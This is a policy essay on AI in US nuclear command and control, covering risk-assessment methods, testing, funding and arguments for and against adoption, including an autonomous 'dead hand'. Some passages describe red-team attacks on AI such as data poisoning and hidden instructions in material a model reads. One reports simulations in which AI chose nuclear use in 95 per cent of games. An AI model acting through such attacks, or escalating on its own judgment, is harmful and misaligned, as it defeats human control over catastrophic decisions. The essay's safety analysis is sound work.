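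Defenders of current policy have a point about the wording. If the Pentagon took "informing" seriously and explained what it required at each stage, the existing promise could cover much of what the critics want inside NC3. Depp and Scharre are close to this position, since most of their proposals would add detail to the rule without replacing it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise proposes turning the broad principle into working safeguards through cooperative security agreements. Firebreaks and disclosure rules can be seen as ways of keeping the promise. Other measures would still be needed for the tracking of rival forces and the risks from conventional war, where advocates of caution have less to offer. The Arms Control Association wants binding rules requiring autonomous weapons to shut down if they lose contact with their controllers. On tracking,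 none of these proposals goes much beyond further study and talks.

### Why the United States would go first

One reason for the United States to act without waiting for Russia or China is that most of the benefit does not depend on them. A false warning in an American system endangers the United States first, whatever other countries do with AI. Lin is pessimistic about treaties because, although satellites can count missile silos, inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it, which a government could easily disguise. He concludes that countries should rely on self-restraint for the risks they create themselves.

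Depp and Scharre believe other countries might follow the American example. The United States published a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and ethical principles for military AI in 2020, and by November 2023 more than 40 countries had joined it in a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. It has also renounced debris-causing antisatellite weapons and publicly explained why they are dangerous. Depp and Scharre suggest doing the same for nuclear-armed drones. They do not assume that rivals share American views of risk. Russia kept Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, and without agreed limits Depp and Scharre expect "creeping automation", in which each step looks small. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published by War on the Rocks, they called the progress since 2024 modest and China's public agreement on human control a valuable first step.

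Shanahan adds that perceptions can be dangerous in themselves. If a rival suspects that the United States is automating its nuclear command, it may respond by putting its forces on higher alert or automating its own command. A clear American statement could reduce that suspicion, to the extent that the rival believes it.

The US record of leadership has a significant gap on nuclear weapons, however. An early draft of the 2023 political declaration asked governments to keep humans in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions. Shanahan notes that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The 40 or more countries that followed the United States in endorsing it therefore made no commitment on nuclear weapons by doing so.

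The easiest commitments for Washington to make would also change the least. The United States would give up almost nothing by promising never to build a dead hand or arm a returning drone with nuclear weapons, since American officers want neither. The promise could still be useful if it discouraged another country from building them. Russian and Chinese planners have more reason to care about American software that can find their missiles, but the United States would give up a real military advantage by limiting that software.

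## The research that is asked for, and who would pay for it

The United States would lose much less by funding research than by giving up software that can find Russian missiles, and the military wants the research too. While he led STRATCOM, General Cotton said the country needed to "direct research efforts to understand the risks of cascading effects of AI models", as well as unexpected behaviour and the indirect ways AI might enter nuclear decisions. A cascading effect is an error in one program that spreads to the programs and people who rely on it. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, quote Cotton to support their view that AI is developing faster than research into its effects on nuclear decisions.

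### Questions without answers

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, invited 30 officials, congressional staff, scholars and funders to a one-day workshop. According to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for assessing a proposed use of AI in NC3, or for comparing it with a change that involves no AI.

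Officials often say that AI would give the president more time. The workshop report recommends comparing AI with the alternatives before adopting it. A simpler technical upgrade might save a minute, and a president who planned to ride out an attack would have less need to hurry. Researchers would have to estimate how many minutes each option saves and what new failure modes it introduces.

Participants also thought the timing was good. Much of the US system was too old to run modern AI, so engineers could still write research findings into the requirements for its replacement. That will become harder as the Pentagon installs the new equipment.

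Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein had already asked the federal government to pay for such work in a 2023 brief for the Future of Life Institute. The brief has the same title as Lin's paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Chaudhry and Klein wanted research on reducing undue trust in machines, keeping military decisions at human speed, and checking whether intelligence is authentic. They added that the research might find improvements to NC3 that do not need AI.

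FAS held a second meeting in February 2026, with more than 60 participants and contributions from Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Donald Bacon, a Republican. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) concluded that testing still lagged behind the development of new uses. Policymakers often did not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and AI developers did not understand nuclear operations well enough to predict how their models would behave in a crisis. The group did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall.

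Both meetings were unrepresentative in some ways. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for them. The 2025 workshop was also unclassified, so its finding shows only that 30 well-informed people knew of no standard they could discuss, and the Pentagon might have a secret one.

### A standard risk assessment

A memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a single framework for assessing AI in NC3 and in the maintenance of nuclear warheads. Its author, a fellow in a part-time policy programme, wants five bodies to write it:

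| Body | Why it would take part |
|---|---|
| STRATCOM | It knows the conditions in which crews would use the software |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Its researchers have experience of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy | It maintains the warheads and has expertise in nuclear safety and simulation |
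| The Pentagon office for nuclear deterrence, chemical and biological defence | It oversees nuclear modernisation and coordinates with other agencies |
| The Pentagon's policy office | It would check that the framework fits defence policy and international commitments |

STRATCOM would then apply the framework with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is already responsible for testing AI across the Pentagon.

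The evaluators would test for confabulation, in which a model confidently presents something false. Public tests for this exist, but the memo calls for tests on data like those the program would handle in service, which may be highly secret. The evaluators would also study how people use the program when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would test information security by staging attacks on the software and its operators, such as tampering with training data or hiding instructions in the material a model reads.

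These criteria are better suited to chatbots than to some of the software closest to a launch decision. A program that filters missile tracks is more likely to miss a real missile or report one that does not exist than to invent a story, and the framework would need to measure both of those errors. The memo also sets no pass mark and does not specify who could stop a program that did badly. STRATCOM would help write the test, run it and use the software that passed, which is a reason to involve evaluators from outside the command. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), published three months after the second meeting, recommends independent review and audit logs for high-risk uses, including systems close to nuclear command.

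The memo would also bring DARPA and CDAO into the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials from the Pentagon and the Department of Energy endorse military requirements for nuclear weapons and approve trade-offs between them. None of its members specialises in AI. DARPA could warn the council about weaknesses while a design was still easy to change, and CDAO could report on how the software performed in testing and in service.

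They could join as full members or attend a subcommittee. The subcommittee would be easier to arrange because the council can create one itself. Full membership would presumably require Congress to amend the law that lists the members. But advisers on a subcommittee might have little influence when the council had to choose between a delay and a riskier system.

### Borrowing from reactor safety

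Saltini and Pan propose measuring the safety of the whole command system with a method from civil nuclear power. They want governments to set a maximum yearly probability of an accidental nuclear launch, then work out whether a given combination of people, AI and older equipment stays below it.

Early US regulators mostly told reactor builders which safety features to install, without calculating how likely an accident was. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study began calculating those probabilities. Its engineers started with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and drew two branches for each safety system, one for it working and one for it failing. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the likelihood of the accident at its end. Engineers call this diagram an event tree, and the wider method probabilistic risk assessment.

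After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, investigators recommended using the method more widely. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The commission also began to specify some of the results it wanted and leave the design to the operator. It explains this approach with the example of a skydiving rule that would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or an automatic device opens it.

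Saltini and Pan think this approach suits AI because countries will use the technology differently and the models keep changing, so a list of required features would soon be out of date. As an example of a target, they suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They want the United States and China to agree on such targets and lead the research into measuring them.

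A small event tree with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose the warning system produces one false alert a year, an analyst fails to recognise it as false 1 time in 100, and a separate cross-check also fails 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the probability that a false alert passes both checks is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

Suppose the analyst and the people doing the cross-check rely on the same AI model. When the model misleads the analyst, it will often mislead the people checking too. If the cross-check fails 1 time in 10 when the analyst has failed, the probability that both fail rises to 1 in 1,000 a year.

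| Step (invented numbers) | Independent checks | Checks that share an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per year | 1 | 1 |
| Analyst fails to catch the alert | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Cross-check fails after the analyst has failed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| False alert passes both checks, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The risk has grown tenfold, but someone who tested each check separately might not notice, since the cross-check could still fail only 1 time in 100 overall. The AI would have to reduce false alerts from one a year to one every ten years to return the risk to its original level. Depp and Scharre suggest requiring two differently built algorithms to agree, to limit this kind of shared failure.

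Officers and the president would still have to act on the alert, so the last row is not the probability of nuclear war. If this were the only route to an accidental launch, meeting Saltini and Pan's target would require those later safeguards to fail no more than 1 time in 1,000 with independent checks, or 1 time in 10,000 with the shared model.

### What the numbers leave out

An event tree covers only the accidents its designers think of. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) states that risk analysis is reliable only if it includes a realistic and, in principle, complete description of how the present could lead to the feared outcome. An engineer assessing the American warning computers before November 1979 could easily have left out the possibility that exercise data would enter the live system, and the calculation would then have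 treated that risk as zero.

Human error is also hard to express as a fixed number. An analyst who misses 1 false alert in 100 on a quiet night might miss far more during a confrontation with Russia, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is difficult to apply to human behaviour, organisations and safety culture.

Deliberate attacks are another problem because, while pipes break by chance, an intruder can choose when to strike and might disable both checks together. No one can confirm a figure of 1 in 10 million a year by waiting to see what happens. In 1978, a review group told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainties.

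Saltini and Pan would therefore keep what reactor engineers call defence in depth, meaning layers of protection that are very unlikely to fail together. They also accept that researchers may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think either result would be useful because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. The method is probably more useful for comparing two designs than for declaring one of them safe, since many of the unknowns affect both.

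### Tests, experiments and wargames

Engineers can get some of the probabilities in an event tree by testing software on recorded data. US satellites and radars have observed many missile tests and space launches, so a program that detects launches can be tested on real examples. But there are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack for testing a program that judges whether a launch is part of one.

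Rare failures also take many tests to find. If a program handles 300 independent test alarms without a mistake, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 time in 100 under the same conditions. To show that it fails less than 1 time in 10,000, it would have to handle about 30,000 alarms without a mistake. Simulations can supply that many, but the less they resemble a real attack, the less reliable the result. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, warned the 2025 workshop against having a language model invent crisis scenarios and then train on them.

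Participants in the 2026 roundtable described AI models as "spiky", or very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A high average score could therefore hide a serious weakness. FAS recommends a special programme to test AI for nuclear uses, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation and the loss of accuracy as conditions change. Evaluators would test the crew and the software together, because a fairly accurate program could do more harm than a less accurate one if it made its users careless.

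Researchers don't need access to a real warning system to study how people react to AI. They could start with the two labels in Depp and Scharre's example, which a background paper for the 2025 workshop presents as a green box for fuelling and a flashing red box for launch preparation. An experimenter could give officers the same satellite data with one of the labels, chosen at random, and record who asked for more evidence. Workshop participants called for more psychological research of this kind, including on how the order and style of options affect a choice. Aguirre notes that people can also distrust software too much, so an experiment should count both the false warnings officers accepted and the correct ones they ignored.

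Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests a useful series of comparisons in a paper for the 2026 roundtable. Presidents now have a binder of nuclear options known as the Black Book. The government could put the same pages on a tablet, then add three-dimensional displays, links to databases, information that the software predicts the president will want, and finally recommendations. Long asks whether each step would change the decision. Experiments could show at which step people stop examining the evidence and start following the software.

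Wargames are better suited to studying how a group behaves. Several teams can play the same invented crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, while the organisers record how quickly each team escalates and whether anyone questions the advice. They can also plant an error in the AI's output and see how far it spreads. The firebreaks project's tabletop exercises are a simpler version. But wargame players know that no one will die, few serving leaders have time to take part, and a handful of games cannot show how often a failure would happen. Wargames are more useful for finding possible failures, which engineers can then add to an event tree.

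Other effects would take years to study. Workshop participants feared that crews who rely on AI would gradually lose the skills they need when it fails. To find out, researchers would have to test the same crews repeatedly without the software.

### AI that could reduce the danger

Some of the proposed research is on ways AI could make nuclear weapons safer. The 2026 FAS report recommends starting with maintenance, logistics, finding weaknesses in computer networks, sorting satellite images and helping to verify agreements.

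Long thinks AI could help the Air Force avoid mistakes like those it made in handling nuclear weapons and components in 2007. That year a crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Software that compared inventory records with movement orders might have caught the error. Researchers could test such a tool on old records without connecting it to nuclear command.

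The 2026 report warns that a tool could take on a more dangerous role without formal approval. For instance, officers might start using an image-sorting program to help judge whether an attack was coming. FAS would require a new review, new tests and new authorisation before a tool moved into a more sensitive role. Otherwise, a good safety record in one job could become an excuse for using the tool in another.

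### Who pays now

The US government has already paid for some of this research. The State Department's arms control bureau commissioned CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), which examined how the United States, Russia and China might use AI in nuclear operations and how Washington could reduce the risks. The Department of Defense supported the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a broader study that Congress required. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the Academies' study grew out of a proposal by Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who wanted leading scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail.

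NNSA also works on AI, but much of the work it discloses is outside nuclear command, such as using AI to model ageing warheads and helping to test commercial AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. Its national laboratories have nuclear expertise and secure computers that would help test NC3 software. There appears to be no published figure for what NNSA, DARPA, CDAO or the laboratories spend on the risks of AI in nuclear command, so it is hard to tell how large the funding gap is.

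Foundations fund much of the public research, and one of the most important, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, has left the field. In 2015 MacArthur began concentrating its grants on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. Its 2020 evaluation of the nuclear programme, summarised in its *Nuclear Challenges*, found that grantees had done significant work to reduce nuclear risk. But it found no clear path to the programme's main goals, which were a stronger and more stable nuclear regime by 2025 and an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. In early 2021 the foundation announced that it would end its nuclear funding in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

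The MacArthur Foundation softened its departure with a last round of 42 grants, totalling more than $30 million from 2020 to 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that its exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new funders such as Longview, an organisation that advises wealthy donors. That estimate covers the whole nuclear field and is now four years old. For comparison, FAS cites a projection that the United States will spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade, or about $5 million every half hour, on operating, maintaining and modernising its nuclear forces.

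Other donors have replaced some of the money, often for work on AI. FAS and the European Leadership Network were among MacArthur's final grantees. The Future of Life Institute has since paid for the FAS meetings. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for Hays's study of NC3 and supports the firebreaks project, which the Arms Control Association's *Special Projects and Programs* dates to February 2026. The German foreign ministry funded SIPRI's work on governing AI and nuclear weapons. The organisations name these funders but give no sums.

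This funding pattern favours workshops, policy papers and small exercises. Following crews for several years or running tens of thousands of realistic simulations would require longer commitments and access to military staff. Toma argues that large grants lasting several years give researchers more freedom to try new approaches than small, restricted grants do. The government would have to be the main funder of tests on actual NC3 software, because it controls the systems and the data.

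### Whether public research can help with secret systems

Critics could object that outsiders cannot assess software they are not allowed to see. A university team does not know how often American sensors produce false alerts or which programs share data. If it guesses wrong, its event tree could be precise but misleading.

Secrecy seriously limits what public research can conclude about a particular system, but many of the open questions are more general. Whether a red warning box makes officers less likely to ask for evidence is mainly a question about people. The finding that two checks are weaker when they share a model holds whatever the secret failure rates are. The 2025 FAS report says more conceptual work on decision time could be done outside classified settings, including work on ways to gain time without AI.

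Public researchers can also develop methods that officials later apply to secret data. The National Academies based their 2023 study on unclassified information. For the second phase, they prepared a version with controlled information and a shorter one for the public. Work on AI in nuclear command could be divided in a similar way, with outsiders publishing and criticising the test methods while cleared staff run the tests and keep the results secret.

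In 2025 Cotton told the Senate that STRATCOM needed data scientists with expertise in AI and platforms "across multiple classifications". The 2026 FAS report recommends secure ways for military operators, AI developers, evaluators and the national laboratories to work together on classified systems, including those not connected to outside networks.

Secrecy would still keep the public from knowing whether the Pentagon had used a good method honestly, or what it did when a program failed. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* suggests that nuclear-armed states consider being more open about how they keep their weapons safe, secure and reliable. A government could disclose that it had tested its warning software, who reviewed the tests and what standard the software had to meet, without revealing the weaknesses the tests found.

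## The case for adopting AI in nuclear command

The officers who run US nuclear forces also want research into the risks, but they do not intend to wait for it. In October 2024, General Cotton told an intelligence conference in Omaha that STRATCOM was already developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex and urgent situations. People who share his view think the United States leads by using AI well in nuclear command while leaving the decisions to humans.

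Proponents of adopting AI in nuclear command argue that it reduces errors, that it preserves deterrence, and that a country that limits its own AI bears the disadvantage alone, because nobody can check whether its rivals do the same. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, an automated launch system might strengthen deterrence and still make an accident more likely.

### What STRATCOM's commanders want

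Cotton argues for AI partly because American sensors collect far more data than analysts can read. In November 2024 he told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that without AI, terabytes of it would "hit the floor". TWZ quotes him as saying that if STRATCOM could not use AI for this, it might as well move to a building with rotary phones. The uses he listed were modest, such as getting through intelligence reports faster and keeping track of the state of his own forces. He promised that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) explains that WOPR is the AI program that controls American nuclear weapons in the film *WarGames*.

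He also expects faster analysis to give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. His example of bringing a president options in minutes instead of hours fits a slow crisis better than a surprise attack, because a president with missiles half an hour away could not have waited hours. In a war that had already lasted for weeks, STRATCOM might have to revise its plans repeatedly, and its officers would usually have time to check the software's work.

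More analysis could also make a decision harder. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Software that condenses a hundred reports into one page saves a president time, but if it also makes it easy for every agency to send a page, the president loses some of that time reading them.

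Supporters also argue that the old equipment must be replaced anyway. Cotton called the US nuclear arsenal a "legacy system" designed for the Soviet threat and regretted that nobody had thought about modernising it 30 years earlier, Seamore reported for the military news site SOFREP. The armed forces must keep the old missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3 running while they build the replacements, the Congressional Research Service notes. General Neuman expects the new digital networks to carry so much data that AI will have to be part of them. This is a good reason to build networks that can run AI, but it does not show that any particular program is ready to run on them.

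Finally, the commanders believe that rivals will not wait. Cotton said in Omaha that the United States was ahead in AI and had to "maintain and expand that lead". Neuman told the 2025 panel that "we're going to lose" if the Air Force does not consider AI. Admiral Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI, autonomous weapons and new sensors were changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). He also said at a conference in Tampa that STRATCOM could no longer assume American military dominance, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*.

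Cotton acknowledged that STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in bringing its data together, because the data came in incompatible formats and combining them was slow, according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). 404 Media's *why the us general in charge of nuclear weapons said he needs* criticized the military for relying on buzzwords without explaining how it would use AI. Cotton was more specific at CSIS three weeks later, but he described tasks rather than programs, and outsiders would need to know the programs to judge whether they were safe.

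### Whether AI would reduce errors

Supporters of adoption think AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, because it can process much more data in a few minutes than a person can. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams made a broad case of this kind in 2021, which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz summarise in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). Cox and Williams would also use AI to look for weaknesses in a country's own NC3, and to help check compliance with arms control agreements by searching satellite images for nuclear sites.

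Williams now directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS, where she hosted a debate in January 2025 on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence specialist who had worked at the Pentagon, argued in favour. She said NC3 consisted of more than 200 Pentagon programs, from radios to satellites, and that AI was suitable for almost all of it except the automated release of nuclear weapons. She admitted exaggerating a little for the debate.

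Mineiro first argued that AI is already part of nuclear command. Engineers use it to design computer chips, and missile-warning systems use it to process signals and images. She also wanted software to identify incoming objects and calculate their flight paths, so that the president could spend more of the warning time thinking about the consequences of his response. Finally, she argued for using AI in planning, exercises and war games, where mistakes do little harm. NNSA already uses supercomputers to model the effects of nuclear weapons.

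Scharre, who spoke against her, did not object to using AI for chip design, aircraft autopilots or even spotting mobile missile launchers in satellite images. These tasks have plenty of data and a clear right answer, and they are much the same in peace and war. He said that predicting a surprise attack would be "a terrible application" because there are no data and the answer depends on context. He also doubted that it would save time, since officials who were unsure whether to believe an algorithm's prediction would have to debate that too.

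Chris Andrews, a fellow at the National Defense University, then asked whether software could help prevent nuclear accidents, which may be the best question for the adopting side. Scharre had listed dozens of American accidents and near misses, most of them due to human failure. Andrews suggested an automated alert for missing weapons, much as Long does, and Scharre agreed that such simple checks could be useful. For more complex systems, Scharre pointed to self-driving cars, which may already be safer than human drivers. Their makers improved them by testing them on real roads and learning from accidents, some of them fatal. That approach would be too dangerous for nuclear command.

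Scharre's comparison is a strong argument against using software to judge whether an attack is real. It is a much weaker argument against software that tracks warheads or predicts equipment failures, because the armed forces do that work every day and can correct mistakes as they find them. He also guessed in January 2025 that an AI system might be right 80 or 90 per cent of the time. AI has improved considerably since then, but better models still lack examples of nuclear war to learn from. The claim that AI reduces errors is therefore convincing for routine work but unproven for the most important judgement, whether an attack is real.

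### Predicting how an enemy would react

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI to be closer to nuclear decisions than a maintenance program would be, but would never let it make them. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that nuclear strategy is mostly about anticipating how an adversary will respond in unprecedented situations. He proposes a model of Chinese decision-making that includes profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed aims, the forces on each side and how much each side believes is at stake.

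Peters imagines American planners asking the model what would happen if they destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. It might give these answers:

| Chinese response in Peters's example | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

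Commanders would treat the result as one input among several. They could also use the model to estimate which of several nuclear strikes would be most likely to end a war and which most likely to provoke an all-out reply. Planners already make guesses like these, often without stating the odds. Using a model would at least force them to write down their assumptions, which a colleague could then challenge.

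Peters concludes that refusing to use such models would be irresponsible if they predict an adversary's behaviour better than people do, but nobody knows how to establish that they do. In his example, the chance of a nuclear attack on American soil adds up to 12 per cent, and a president would badly want to know whether the true figure was nearer 2 or 40. By ordinary statistical standards, distinguishing a 2 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one would take more than a thousand comparable crises for each option, and there has never been a crisis like the one he describes.

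The Soviet Union once used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop Again* that this bias contributed to the 1983 scare, when Moscow put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. An American model of China's leaders would depend just as much on what American analysts already believed about them.

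Peters himself cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts. He takes the result as a warning against letting AI decide. It is also a reason to doubt AI's forecasts, since a model that readily uses nuclear weapons in a game may predict that Chinese leaders will do the same.

### Deterrence and unilateral limits

The claim about deterrence is separate from the one about errors. An enemy is less likely to attack if it believes the United States will detect the attack, get an order out and retaliate. Cotton said adversaries must know that American nuclear command is ready at all times and that they cannot defeat it.

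AI that protects nuclear command networks fits this argument well. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's networks did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack. If real leaders would be similarly tempted, software that finds and fixes the weaknesses first would make war less likely without threatening anyone.

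Other parts of Cotton's argument are harder to reconcile with stability. He said that superior technology enhances deterrence by creating uncertainty in an adversary's calculations. An uncertain adversary might hold back, but it might also put its missiles on higher alert. He also said that AI would help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. Closer integration could worsen the entanglement that advocates of caution fear. When Andrews asked Mineiro how rivals would see American adoption, she agreed there was room for "real consternation" and said she would use AI mainly for processing data.

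The most direct challenge to American restraint is the claim that limits on AI in nuclear command might bind only the United States. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argue that arms control becomes untenable if a single nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part. Even if every country announced the same limits, inspectors could hardly verify them in software. Congress and the American press can embarrass officials who break a public promise, but Russian and Chinese leaders face much less of that pressure.

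How much of a disadvantage this would be depends on what the rule forbids. Giving up automated launch would be a very small disadvantage, but a ban on using AI to sort intelligence could be a large one. The claim also doesn't rebut Lin's position, since he expects no verification and recommends self-restraint anyway. The commanders' argument is therefore stronger against the Arms Control Association's broad restrictions than against a short list of prohibited systems.

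### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) go much further than Cotton, Mineiro or Peters. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argue that the United States may need an AI system that can order nuclear retaliation by itself.

Proponents worry that leaders will have less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and later missiles cut the warning to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and follow indirect routes might give no useful warning, and an enemy could use them to destroy parts of the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) before its main attack.

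Lowther and McGiffin consider three options besides an AI system. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles by road and rail. It could improve its intelligence and attack first when it saw an enemy preparing to strike. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to respond as it has and agreed to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin think such a threat produced the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. They see serious drawbacks in all three options and offer the AI system as a fourth.

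Under this option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and send the orders. The Soviet Perimeter left the last step to a human crew, but the American system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Lowther and McGiffin admit that such a system would be hard to train, because a computer cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars as it can from repeated games of Go. They also write that AI is "no panacea" and that facing the problem matters more to them than choosing this option. In their 2024 follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they say the system would partly address the danger, which they thought had grown with China's nuclear build-up and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

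O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The usual objection is that US submarines already serve the same purpose more safely. Some would survive any surprise attack, so an enemy has to expect retaliation however fast its missiles fly, and the president does not need to decide in six minutes.

Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans, and possibly the loss of the country's leaders. But automatic retaliation would not stop warheads already in flight. It could save those lives only by deterring the attack, and the submarines do that too. Their system would also depend on detecting the attack, which stealthy missiles make difficult. Because it would act on warning, a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1983 could lead directly to a launch.

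Submarines do not solve the whole problem, because someone with the authority to give their crews a valid order must also survive, along with a way to send it. Airborne command posts and sturdier communications would help with both and leave the decision to a person. Submarines also may not stay hidden forever. Schneider's podcast interview with Vaddi and McGuire covered the possibility that AI will make the oceans transparent. If that happened, the reply to Lowther and McGiffin would be much weaker. The interview also covered why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

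### Testing whether an automated threat is more credible

In theory, automation can strengthen a threat. War on the Rocks explains that Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, argued that the more automatic a response is, the less reason an enemy has to test whether the threat is serious. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still swerve.

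Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and on members of the House of Commons. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In one version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the other two, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO did so. Putin controlled the launch himself in one of these versions. In the other, he had given control to an AI system that would fire automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack, and Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

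The researchers ran the experiment three times and registered their predictions in advance. In September 2023 they recruited 800 members of the public, who all read the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats, chosen at random. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people and milder wording that left out a line saying a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read all three versions.

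In the first public study, people put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon 12.3 percentage points higher when the launch was automated than when Putin controlled it, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent under automation. Most of these results held in the second study, but the effect on people's willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

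The MPs reacted much less:

| Average answer of 117 MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the red line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not make the threat more credible to the MPs. The difference between 38.5 and 39.1 per cent could easily be chance, and so could the difference in accident risk. But the automated threat made them more willing to back down. Their support for crossing the red line was about 9 percentage points lower than when Putin kept control, a shift of 0.18 points on the full scale. The evidence for the 0.18-point shift is thin because the researchers tested only for an increase in opposition. A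 test for a change in either direction would probably not have found it significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might yield to an automated threat they find no more believable than a non-automated one. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of its credibility, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down to a machine. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), written for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but it increased credibility only among the public.

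These results give Lowther and McGiffin some support. Handing a launch decision to a machine can change what an opponent is willing to do, even when that opponent has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to fight.

But the experiment tested Putin's threat to use nuclear weapons to protect a conquest, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. People have good reason to doubt a threat like Putin's because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Few governments doubt that the United States would retaliate against a nuclear attack, so automation would add less credibility. British MPs may also react differently from the Russian or Chinese leaders whom an American system would have to deter.

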